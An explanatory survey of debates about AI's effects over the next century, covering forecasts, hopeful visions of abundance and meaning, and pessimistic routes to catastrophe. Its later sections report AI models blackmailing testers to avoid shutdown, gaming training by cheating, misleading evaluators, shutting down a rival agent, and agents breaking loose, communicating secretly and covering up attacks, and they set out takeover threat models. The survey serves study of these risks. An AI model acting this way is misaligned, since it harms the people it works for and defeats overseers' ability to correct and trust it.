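# Hopeful and pessimistic views of the next 50 to 100 years under advanced AI

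## What are hopeful and pessimistic views of the next century arguing about?

Advanced artificial intelligence is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most intellectual work, including scientific research. Several companies are trying to build it, and people who expect them to succeed disagree sharply about the decades that would follow. Some expect long and healthy lives, great wealth and answers to old scientific problems. Others expect humans to lose control of AI, or someone to use it to cause a disaster or set up a tyranny that nobody can remove. Many other people doubt that AI will change the world nearly this much.

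The argument usually covers the next 50 to 100 years, much of which people alive today could live to see. A child born in 2026 turns 50 in 2076 and 100 in 2126, and someone who is 30 today would be 80 in 2076. Some predictions are for much sooner. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects human and machine intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s, when that child would be about 20. More cautious writers don't look as far ahead. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with guidance from over 100 experts, sets out possible paths for AI only as far as 2030.

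### The main terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI about as capable as skilled humans across nearly all non-physical work. Definitions vary in strictness. Bengio and colleagues require a system to equal or surpass humans on all or almost all cognitive tasks, while the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, require only human-level intelligence across a range of tasks. A system that proves hard theorems but has poor judgment about which research to pursue might meet the looser definition but not the stricter one. Current systems are roughly in this position. According to thezvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the AI commentator Ethan Mollick calls one of the newest models "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI".

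Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in almost every intellectual field. Many who expect AGI think superintelligence would follow quickly through an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI makes the next one more capable.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Developers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they train the system on a measurable substitute, and it may learn to satisfy the substitute without doing what they intended. Bengio and colleagues note that the intentions may belong to a developer, a user, a community or society as a whole. Alignment protects against loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it, but it does not protect against a dictator whose AI does exactly what the dictator wants.

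An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The second half of the definition covers futures in which nobody has to die, such as a permanent world tyranny. A war that killed a billion people would not qualify if civilization recovered.

### What AI can do in December 2026

AI now does some intellectual work better than any human expert and does other work poorly. In November, Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unsolved since 1859. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. The company's newest model also solved two open problems in black hole physics, designed three working electronic devices from scratch, and converted the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem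 into a computer-checkable form in 30 hours, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In another trial, it coordinated more than 1,000 AI subagents for eight days and produced a prototype operating system that starts up on a laptop, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. AI is less reliable at everyday research. Inside OpenAI, AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) complete an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* still describes humans as central to the work. AI is weaker still at tasks that require judgment. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, had models design new tests of AI ability, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's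 Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### How much will AI change society?

Public arguments about AI tend to mix two questions: how much AI will change society, and whether the change will be good. Fisher and Severini think the question of size has to come first, because debating whether a transformation will be good or bad assumes that it will happen. They sort answers to that first question into two camps, transformationalists and skeptics, and divide each into a strong and a weak variant.

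Transformationalists expect AI to alter human society profoundly, for better or worse. In the strong variant, this change is inevitable. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, gave the argument its lasting form in 1993. He reasoned that technology keeps accelerating, that machines will at some point set off an intelligence explosion, and that people will stop at nothing to build such machines first because the advantage over rivals is so great. Kurzweil later tried to answer the objection that every technology eventually stops improving. He agrees that each one follows an S-curve, slow at first, then steep, then flat, but argues that a new technology takes over as the old one flattens. Each curve is steeper than the last, so the overall trend keeps growing exponentially.

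The weak variant holds that a radical transformation is probable rather than inevitable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2009 that it depends on present trends in technology continuing and on superintelligence being technically possible. He thought both conditions were likely to hold but that neither was guaranteed.

Skeptics of the weak variant accept that long-range forecasting is reasonable but reach a different forecast. Their leading figure is Theodore Modis, whose early research supplied much of Kurzweil's data. Modis argues that growth under competition always runs into limits, so what Kurzweil takes for an exponential is the steep middle of one large S-curve. Kurzweil replies that they differ only over how long the levelling-off will take. It is very hard to tell who is right while growth is still steep, and Modis has called a plateau too early before. In 2005 he fitted an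 S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to settle at about 72%, but the American figure is now around 92%.

Strong skeptics decline to make long-range predictions. The philosopher Margaret Boden holds that predictions about technology in the distant future either mean little or deserve less attention than nearer ones, given the obstacles AI still faces. Fisher and Severini see a similar attitude in the economist Daron Acemoglu, who limited his own estimate of AI's effects to ten years. Neither Boden nor Acemoglu is predicting an uneventful century. "Strong" therefore has a different sense in each camp, since strong transformationalists are certain what the future holds, while strong skeptics think nobody can know.

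Fisher and Severini trace the disagreement between hopeful and pessimistic views to beliefs about three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology and whether anyone could recognise it, how far ahead it makes sense to predict, and whether technology as a whole will speed up, hold steady or stall. They see the disagreement as mostly non-technical and argue that none of the answers can be scientifically proven.

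That claim, from January 2025, now looks too sweeping. Philosophers who follow John Searle may still deny that a machine that proves the Riemann hypothesis is really intelligent, but this has little bearing on how much such machines will change mathematics. An argument of Acemoglu's has held up better. He wrote that where nobody has good information about what counts as a successful outcome, AI has to learn from human behavior and so will not outperform humans. Machines can check mathematical proofs, so the recent theorems are not a counterexample. The weak results on METR's judgment tasks are what he would have expected.

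Other skeptics now base their arguments on records of AI at work rather than on the nature of intelligence. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calls AI's real-world abilities impressive, but uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that they fall far short of the benchmarks and forecasts that point to imminent superintelligence. Evidence can settle this kind of dispute about the next few years, but it is much less able to settle one about 2076.

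### Will the change be good?

Crossing the two questions gives four positions.

| | Mostly good | Mostly bad |
|---|---|---|
| AI transforms society | Long lives, abundance, rapid discovery | Loss of control, engineered disaster, permanent tyranny |
| AI changes society about as much as earlier technologies did | Cheaper and faster work within a familiar economy | Unemployment, concentrated wealth, mass deception |

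Sam Altman of OpenAI, who has written that technology will soon produce an "unimaginably great" future, belongs at the top left. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, on how a superintelligent machine might come to threaten humanity, belongs at the top right. The two top cells share a row because a hopeful and a pessimistic transformationalist can agree on every technical point. For example, both might believe that AI will soon automate AI research, that superintelligence will come soon after, and that researchers could learn to align it if they had five extra years. The one who trusts governments and companies to secure those years will be hopeful about the century, and the one who doesn't will be pessimistic.

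Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks and has warned publicly of extinction, attributes the difference between utopians and pessimists to mood. In the remarks, which Fisher and Severini cite, he added that he is "mildly depressed". Mood cannot be the whole explanation, because some transformationalists also disagree about whether AI can be controlled. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reviews experts' public statements and finds two schools that largely agree on how fast and how powerful AI will become. One school expects the builders of superintelligence to keep it under control, which would let the first to succeed dominate everyone else. The other expects control to fail and humanity to die out or permanently lose its power.

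Even if people can control a superintelligence, much the same technology could lead to a good or bad outcome depending on who holds it. Among the writers that Amadori and colleagues quote on decisive AI power, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, imagines democracies turning a lead in AI into a lasting advantage over autocracies. Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher, and his co-authors warn that AI surveillance might sustain an unshakeable totalitarian regime.

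Skeptics reject the whole top row. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania says he regards AI as a normal technology, and he groups people who expect unlimited prosperity with people who expect the end of the world. He writes that both listen to industry insiders, while he prefers to watch the markets. Skeptics' own views, in the bottom row, range from very optimistic to gloomy, with the gloomy ones involving lost jobs and mass manipulation.

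The line between the table's rows is also less clear than it looks. Some of the people whom Amadori and colleagues place among those expecting limited change think AI will do nearly all human work while people live on as owners and consumers, which most readers would call a transformation.

### Forecasts, scenarios and conditional claims

People also talk past one another because they make different kinds of claim. A forecast is a claim about what will probably happen, ideally with a date and a probability. A scenario describes something that could happen, in enough detail to think it through, without giving a probability. A conditional claim is about what will happen if people act in a certain way.

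All three were in circulation in November 2026, after METR reported that AI development at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. That month Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of runaway AI progress, said that the intelligence explosion does seem to be coming in 2027, which turned the scenario into a forecast. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi gives a lower forecast, a somewhat under 50% chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, and complains that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the baseline when it is only a possibility. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who expects that if AI goes through the feedback loop of improving itself, the resulting systems will be capable of overpowering human civilization very easily in a conflict.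 Her claim would become a prophecy of doom if it dropped the condition and said that AI will overpower humanity, rather than that it could. Mother Jones adds that even among the small circle most worried about AI, few regard such outcomes as inevitable.

Hope is often conditional too. Amodei's picture of democracies in the lead opens with "If we can do all this". Conditions can apply to the pace of events as well as their outcome. thezvi allows that companies or governments may act together to slow AI down, which would move his own dates later. One person can consistently believe that the century goes well if governments secure time for safety work and badly if companies race. Two people who accept both statements may still disagree about which condition will be met, and to resolve that they need evidence about politics and institutions more than about software.

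Strong transformationalists treat the arrival of AGI as certain. Fisher and Severini think a government or company that believes this has every reason to try to build AGI first. If AGI ever becomes inevitable, they argue, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

Conditional warnings are also hard to judge afterwards. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, said in November that there was "a reasonable chance" of a mass-casualty disaster or the overthrow of the government within six months, and he called for a pause in development. If governments impose the pause and neither happens by May 2027, his supporters will credit the pause and his critics will say there was never any danger.

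## What do hopeful views expect, and why?

Amodei's picture of democracies in the lead comes from his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, about what AI could do for people if everything goes right. He starts from "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. It could work alone for weeks on anything a person can do at a computer, and its owners could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and describes the five to ten years after it arrives.

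The condition "if everything goes right" excludes much of what pessimists fear. For instance, Amodei assumes that the system will not try to harm anyone, and he gives no probability that the whole condition will hold. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, the essay on risks that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes as a sequel, he says only that the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully.

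### Where more intelligence would help

Amodei borrows a method from economics, asking how much extra intelligence helps when other things are in short supply. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring another pilot, and a research project may gain just as little from another genius. Experiments on living cells take as long as the cells take to grow. Particle physicists lack the data to choose between their theories, and more intelligence would not supply it. Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead, and laws and habits hold up many projects that are not intellectually difficult. Amodei expects AI to find ways around some of these obstacles over time, for example by designing better experiments. His case therefore depends on how much of each problem is due to a lack of intelligence.

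He is most confident about biology and health, where he expects AI to produce 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. He applies the same reasoning to neuroscience and expects cures or very effective treatments for most mental illness, including depression, schizophrenia and addiction. He is less sure about economic development, because corruption and weak institutions are human problems that intelligence may not solve. He hopes AI will advance peace and democracy but sees no strong reason why it would, since it can help both sides of a conflict and improve propaganda and surveillance. He says he has no clear answers about work and meaning.

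Much then depends on who gets the benefits. Income per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. In Amodei's "dream scenario", poor countries grow by 20% a year, twice the rate that several East Asian economies sustained in the late twentieth century. He says this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income in five to ten years. Ignoring population growth, $2,000 would grow to about $5,000 in five years and $12,400 in ten, so it would take about ten years to get close to China's level. Income per person would then still be only about a sixth of the present US level.

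Amodei expects AI's benefits to spread, partly because health campaigns wiped out smallpox and mobile phones reached much of Africa through ordinary markets. He guesses that about half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. Phones are an easy case, though, because people can buy them with their earnings. Amodei himself thinks AI will eventually become so cheap and capable that the present economic system stops making sense. He suggests possible replacements, including a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), but suspects it would be only a small part of the solution. He doesn't explain how people whose labor nobody needs would secure their share, which is a serious gap in the hopeful case.

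Amodei also sells the technology he is hopeful about, and he acknowledges the problem. He says Anthropic has written little about AI's benefits partly to avoid sounding like a propagandist. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, is less reserved. It calls the development of AI a "moral obligation" and expects it to make the world warmer and nicer. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) complain that many technology chiefs hail AI as humanity's savior, and they think extreme positions, whether hopeful or pessimistic, get in the way of governing it.

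Commercial pressure can also narrow a vision. DeepMind's founders set out to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, but according to *Positive visions for AI*, corporate and product concerns have since replaced much of that ambition. A financial interest is a good reason to check an argument's premises, though it doesn't refute the argument. Amodei's doubts about peace and jobs are unlikely to help sales, so they deserve some extra weight. It also matters that some people with no AI company to promote share his hopes.

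### The record of past gains

The psychologist Steven Pinker opened a workshop on AI at the European Parliament in October 2017 by arguing that human life has been getting better and that there is good reason to expect this to continue (European Parliament, 2018).

Amodei uses a version of the same argument. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century, so he calls another doubling, to 150, "on trend" for a further century of progress. However, most of the earlier gain came from preventing early deaths, especially among children. Once nearly every child survives, another doubling requires slowing aging itself. Amodei accepts that the methods would differ, but replies that smooth trends in complex things always combine very different causes. Kurzweil's stacked S-curves rest on the same idea, and both arguments hold only if the next cause arrives in time. Amodei points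 to drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%, which is encouraging but far short of doubling a human life.

His cancer forecast is stronger, because it doesn't require such a break with the past. Cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for several decades. If that continued for a century, the rate would fall by about 87%, which fits his claim that ordinary science is on course to eliminate most cancer. He also thinks a 95% reduction is possible, but that would take almost 150 years at 2% a year, so even a century of compressed progress would fall short unless the yearly decline also sped up.

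Past trends are a less reliable guide to future safety than to future health. Amodei notes that people at the start of the twentieth century thought there would be no more wars, and that American policymakers once expected trade to make China more liberal. Decades of peace are also weak evidence about the chance of a rare and enormous disaster.

Pinker and Olle Häggström, a statistician on the panel, disagreed over one such case, a swarm of robots that use facial recognition to attack people. Häggström gives his account in Bentley, Brundage and colleagues' *¿Debemos temer a la inteligencia artificial?* (2018), the Spanish edition of the panelists' papers. Pinker argued that only a madman would build such a swarm, and that madmen get little chance because large teams now do the engineering. Häggström answered that a large team built the atomic bomb. He calls optimism rational only if it means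 holding a well-calibrated view of an uncertain future and acting as though present choices might improve it.

Another panelist, the computer scientist Peter Bentley, was reassuring because he thought superintelligence would never arrive. He argued that each new problem requires people to invent a new algorithm. That premise looks weak now that a single AI model can do both mathematics and engineering.

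### Can AI help with the problems it creates?

People may have better tools for the next set of problems, even if past progress guarantees nothing. AI systems take in far more information than people can, process it faster, and can practice a task millions of times. 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* concludes from this that some AI tools could help society make the difficult decisions that advanced AI will require. Amodei says researchers could examine an AI legal adviser for hidden bias in a way that nobody can examine a judge.

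One difficulty is that the help could arrive after the emergency. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists better tools for coordination and government among the benefits of very fast AI progress, but warns that people must deal with a long list of dangers before they can enjoy those benefits. Another difficulty is trust, because a developer who can't tell whether one AI system is honest won't learn much by asking another that the same company trained in the same way. A third is that attackers get better tools too.

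The argument is most convincing where people can easily check the answer, as with a mathematical proof. There is no similarly easy way to check decisions about war, law or how fast to develop AI. These decisions resemble the judgment tasks on which METR found current models weak, so the decisions governments most need help with may be the last ones AI can improve.

### Conditional optimism

Miles Brundage, then a technology policy researcher at Oxford, also spoke at the Brussels workshop. His paper *Scaling Up Humanity* defends what he calls conditional optimism. In the version that Bentley and colleagues include, he first sets out the conditions. Developers must solve alignment and keep AI systems from resisting human control. Societies must prevent an undue concentration of power and wealth, and competitors must not neglect safety in a race to get ahead. Brundage then asks what people would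 gain if all these conditions were met.

Brundage notes that a company can copy a good translation program for millions of users at once, while each additional human translator has to be trained. If AI becomes competent at science and engineering, the same copying could greatly speed up discovery. He expects two other large benefits. AI could help people and countries cooperate, and it could free everyone from unwanted work while keeping their standard of living high.

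One hopeful argument is that AI could help countries cooperate. Two countries may both prefer to disarm but keep their weapons because neither can tell whether the other is cheating. Brundage suggests that cheap drones and automated analysis could detect cheating, and that some forms of encryption would let an AI system analyze data without any official seeing it. He acknowledges that the same surveillance could support a stable, worldwide dictatorship. The encryption would help only people whose government agrees to use it.

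On leisure, he thinks a reasonable minimum is that everyone could live at least as well as any human has lived so far. Häggström worries that even if someone designs a good society without work, the transition from the present one could bring unprecedented inequality and unrest.

Brundage says he is not making a prediction. He knows of no reason why the political difficulties should be insurmountable, but this is weak grounds for optimism, since people have fought many avoidable wars. He also assumes that AI is necessary for each benefit he describes. Other optimists agree that AI is valuable but doubt that it has to be general and autonomous.

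### Hope without autonomous AI

Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote the "Tool AI" scenario for the Foresight Institute, drawing on interviews with economists, scientists and AI researchers. In this future, developers focus on powerful systems with limited agency, which assist human experts instead of pursuing long projects on their own. The hope is that such tools could deliver many of the benefits usually associated with AGI. The scenario runs to 2035, and the Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* offers it as a starting point for criticism, without predicting or endorsing it.

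Anthony Aguirre, one of the people they interviewed, makes a similar case in *Keep The Future Human*. He responds to the idea of a server farm full of digital geniuses by pointing out that the world already has millions of talented people. He argues that medical researchers and chemists want better tools and would make enormous gains with them. He concedes that this route takes longer.

Because of the delay, some people will die of diseases that faster research would have cured in time. But a system that waits for instructions has fewer opportunities to act against its users' wishes, although a malicious user can still instruct it to do harm. The bigger obstacle in December 2026 is that companies already sell agents that carry out long tasks. A Tool AI future would now require governments or customers to reject these profitable products.

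### Purpose when nobody needs your work

Tool AI would at least keep people useful. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom supposes that people build superintelligence safely and use it well, then asks what they would live for.

Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, explains that Bostrom separates two problems. "Shallow redundancy" is the loss of jobs. Bostrom thinks society could deal with it by developing a culture of leisure, in which people learn to fill their lives with art, sport, nature, games and conversation. "Deep redundancy" is the loss of the need for almost any human effort. For example, people wouldn't need to exercise if tiny robots could condition their bodies during sleep, or to study if AI could edit knowledge directly into their brains.

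Amodei answers worries about meaning by saying that most people are not the best in the world at anything and don't seem to mind. He can spend a day trying to get faster at cycling up a mountain even though others are much faster. This is a good reply to someone who has lost a job to a better performer, but it helps less with deep redundancy, where the cyclist doesn't even need to ride to get fit.

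Bostrom is still optimistic. He argues that intense pleasure and beauty might make up for some loss of meaning, and that AI could set people absorbing challenges, which he calls "artificial purpose". The philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory of meaning is harder to reconcile with this optimism. Metz holds that a meaningful life must be directed toward the good in a way that actually produces value, which would rule out people whose efforts add nothing. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good may be enough.

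Hammerton finds Bostrom's discussion effective but incomplete, because Bostrom doesn't show how to weigh extra pleasure against lost meaning or systematically defend his own theory against its rivals. A critic quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* also complains that Bostrom surveys possible answers without committing to specific predictions. Amodei's other suggestion, that meaning comes mostly from relationships, may be more promising, because your friends want your company, which even a charming machine can't provide for you.

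### Surviving and flourishing

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks most people set their hopes too low. In *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), the first of a series of essays, he treats surviving and flourishing as separate achievements. Surviving means avoiding a near-term existential catastrophe, which he defines as one that leaves the future with almost no value. Flourishing is how good the future is if humanity survives, as a share of the best feasible future. In *The basic case for better futures*, MacAskill and Trammell (2025) multiply the two to estimate the expected value of the future.

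In an illustration he says is close to his own view, MacAskill assumes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and that, if it does, the future will be 10% as valuable as the best feasible one. The expected value is then 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of the value of the best feasible future.

| Change | Chance of surviving | Value if humanity survives | Expected value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 10% | 8% | |
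| Remove all risk of catastrophe | 100% | 10% | 10% | 2 points |
| Make every surviving future the best one | 80% | 100% | 80% | 72 points |
| Improve surviving futures slightly | 80% | 12.5% | 10% | 2 points |

Making surviving futures as good as possible would therefore add 36 times as much value as guaranteeing survival. Raising the value of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% of the best possible would do as much good as removing all risk of catastrophe.

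The argument depends mostly on the 10% figure, which MacAskill defends by saying that the best futures are a narrow target. Asked to imagine utopia, people tend to describe their own society with more of what they like and without its worst faults. He thinks the best feasible future could improve on that utopia far more than that utopia improves on the present. On that view, all five of Amodei's hopes could come true and humanity might still miss most of what was possible. MacAskill doesn't describe the best future, because he thinks people today have almost no idea what it would be like. He would aim first for "viatopia", a society with very little existential risk that keeps many options open and makes its major decisions carefully.

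The same formula gives a different answer for someone who thinks a free, healthy and prosperous world already achieves 90% of what is possible. If the chance of survival is still 80%, removing all risk of catastrophe gains 18 points, while perfecting the future gains only 8. In general, perfecting the future gains more whenever the chance of survival is higher than the value of a surviving future as a share of the best possible one.

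MacAskill's formula includes later generations' improvements in the value of a surviving future, so it already accounts for the objection that humanity should survive first and improve things later. Someone who trusts later generations to do well would enter a figure higher than 10%.

The factor of 36 also compares complete success on survival with complete success on flourishing, and nobody can deliver either. For small improvements the factor falls to eight, because one extra percentage point of survival adds 0.1 points of expected value while one extra point of flourishing adds 0.8. Money would still be better spent on survival if the same sum bought more than eight points of survival for each point of flourishing. MacAskill regards this uncertainty about what can actually be done as the strongest argument against his view. He suggests starting with work such as preventing small groups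 from concentrating power, and giving AI good values of its own as well as making it correctable. But he claims only that flourishing deserves roughly as much priority as survival.

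## By what routes do pessimists think the century could go wrong?

MacAskill's illustration gave humanity an 80% chance of surviving, which leaves a 20% chance of catastrophe. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, is one of the fullest accounts of how a catastrophe might happen. He returns to the country of geniuses in a datacenter from *Machines of Loving Grace*, but considers it as a national security adviser would. He supposes that 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appear in about 2027 and can take ten actions for every one that other countries take. The adviser would want to know what the new country intended and who controlled it. Even a peaceful one might cause mass unemployment or leave most wealth in very few hands.

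The two essays are consistent because they share a premise. Amodei thinks a system that could do a century of medical research in a decade would also have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. He calls the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling, but he thinks it would be absurd to see nothing to worry about.

Pessimists differ over who would end up with the power that most people lose. AI systems might take it, or a small group of people might use AI to take it. People might also lose it gradually, without anyone seizing it. Another danger is that someone uses AI to engineer a pandemic, which could happen without any change in who holds power.

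### Loss of control

The best-known version of this argument is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They begin with how companies train modern AI models, by adjusting billions of numbers until the outputs score well. Developers don't write a model's goals into its code, and they can't simply read them from those numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which favored people who sought out energy-rich food because they left more descendants. But those descendants enjoy sweetness for its own sake and have invented sweeteners with no calories.

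A model that has practiced many difficult tasks may learn to seek power whatever else it aims for, because money, computing capacity and freedom from interference help with almost any task. It would also have a reason to resist correction, since it can't achieve its present goals if people retrain it or switch it off. Developers can fix a weak system that resists, but one far more capable than they are might hide its aims until resistance was likely to succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares think such a system would kill everyone without hating anyone, because it would have other uses for the resources people need to live. They also think developers get only one attempt, since nobody would be left to learn from the failure.

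Amodei says this argument mistakes a vague story about incentives for a proof. In practice, he says, models don't single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. They absorb a wide range of humanlike characters from human writing, and later training mostly selects among them. But some of these characters are dangerous. A model might imitate the rebellious machines of science fiction, or conclude from arguments about animal suffering that humanity should die. Amodei denies that misalignment is inevitable, or that theory alone shows it to be probable, but he still considers it a real risk.

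His version of the argument is easier to defend because it requires only that some models go wrong persistently and that some of those are powerful. It doesn't depend on a theory of how every capable mind behaves. But it gives much less support to the certainty in Yudkowsky and Soares's title.

### What the evidence on loss of control supports

Much of the early evidence came from laboratory experiments. When Anthropic told Claude that it was about to be shut down, the model sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the switch, and other companies' models often did the same. In another experiment, Amodei reports, Anthropic told Claude not to cheat but trained it in environments where cheating was possible. After cheating, the model began to behave destructively in other ways, as if it had decided that it was a bad person. Few people would have predicted this, or that Anthropic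 would solve the problem by telling the model to cheat whenever it could, on the grounds that this would reveal flaws in the training.

Critics call such experiments traps. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed, and he points out that the cheating experiment used Anthropic's real training environments.

In 2026, evidence began to come from outside the laboratory. AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and were attacking other companies by July, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post by Yudkowsky, Soares (posting as So8res) and Sabien (2026) marking the first anniversary of the book of the same name. The best-known target was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents communicated secretly through message boards, broke into outside databases and covered up their cheating, according to Breakthrough Journal's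 *p(Doom) Is Stupid*.

In four cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's models also gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' computers. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left the tests connected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. These cases are hard to interpret because a model that believes it is in a simulation isn't knowingly attacking anyone. Anthropic wrote to Congress that the faulty setup explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did, but later walked the letter back, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

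Christiano expanded on his warning about the next six months in three lectures in Toronto in November. He argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores, and that they increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalize cheating, a model sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly. According to Wiblin's *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he thinks the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. The main differences were that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles to overcome and didn't aim to take over completely.

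Those are large omissions. The attack is good evidence that agents will break rules and hide it to score well, but much weaker evidence that they would try to take power. Breakthrough Journal finds little sign that the agents acted of their own volition. But volition matters less than this suggests, because a company whose database has been emptied has the same problem either way. The same article accepts that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

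Christiano says there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He means that AI systems would pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that a president could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. He thinks the odds would be roughly even if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could, though he expects them to go more slowly. In September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 15% over three years, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), and he describes any such number as a subjective opinion.

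Christiano's dates depend on AI speeding up its own development. He argues that AI brought more progress in mathematics in October than the previous decade had, and that machine learning research is similar enough to mathematics that the same could happen there. This could produce billions of systems that think faster than people and outperform the best humans at everything. They could attack computer networks, manipulate people, design new weapons and commandeer robots, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). Christiano concedes that machine learning is messier than mathematics and more often short of computing power. His three-year date is therefore less certain than his account of how training goes wrong.

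Outside reviewers were less alarmed about the models that existed in the summer. In August, Anthropic raised its own rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". In controlled tests designed to bring out bad behavior, its Mythos 5 model had misled evaluators about the quality of its work and shut down a rival agent, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's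 internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed it, though it removed nothing.

A reassurance that depends on limited ability gets weaker as models become more capable, and Anthropic has released more capable ones since July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its assessment that abilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models grow. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger from AI that automates AI research. It again rates the catastrophic risk from the July models as low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

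Better tests would settle some of this, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of measuring loss-of-control risk "nascent". When a model does well on an alignment test, it is hard to tell whether training has made it trustworthy or taught it to pass. Developers can't try a model in every situation, and models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them. When Anthropic's researchers altered one model's internal beliefs so that it no longer thought it was in a test, it behaved worse. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, however, models that often reasoned about being tested obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Test results may therefore make a model look better or worse than it is.

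### Can people correct AI as they go?

A reasonable reply is that people make most technologies safe by trial and error. Developers have found blackmail, cheating and break-ins while the damage was still small, and they have fixed some of the causes. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, even evhub (2025), a worried Anthropic researcher, considers most current models pretty well aligned. Amodei is optimistic that better training, research into what happens inside models, public disclosure and laws can together deal with the danger.

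Trial and error works as long as people notice failures and survive them. Both conditions could fail once models become better at hiding what they do than their developers are at detecting it. Well-behaved AI systems might keep the others in check, as people restrain one another, unless many systems fail in the same way at once. Amodei points out that this could happen because companies use similar training methods.

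People recovered from the incidents of summer 2026, but they could not recover from a takeover as Christiano defines it, because nobody could stop the systems in charge. They would have to correct the problem before a takeover, and even that could be difficult. According to thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano thinks that if a company built a very powerful system and held it back for safety reasons, there is a good chance someone would steal it.

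### Gradual disempowerment

Even if developers solve these problems and every AI system does what its owner asks, people could still lose control of their societies, according to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. The paper argues that institutions look after people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and culture needs people to create it and pass it on. AI could remove each of these needs without anyone planning it.

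In the economy, employers will tend to replace workers with AI systems that do the same jobs more cheaply, and rivals that refuse will lose business. As wages become a smaller share of income, people lose the influence they have through strikes and spending. Companies would then have more reason to serve whoever still had money, including other companies run largely by AI.

The state could also get richer while depending less on its citizens. Imagine an economy with a total income of 100, of which 60 goes to wages, and a government that taxes all income at 30%. The government collects 30, including 18 from wages. Now suppose AI makes the economy five times larger but cuts the wage share to 10%.

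| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 500 |
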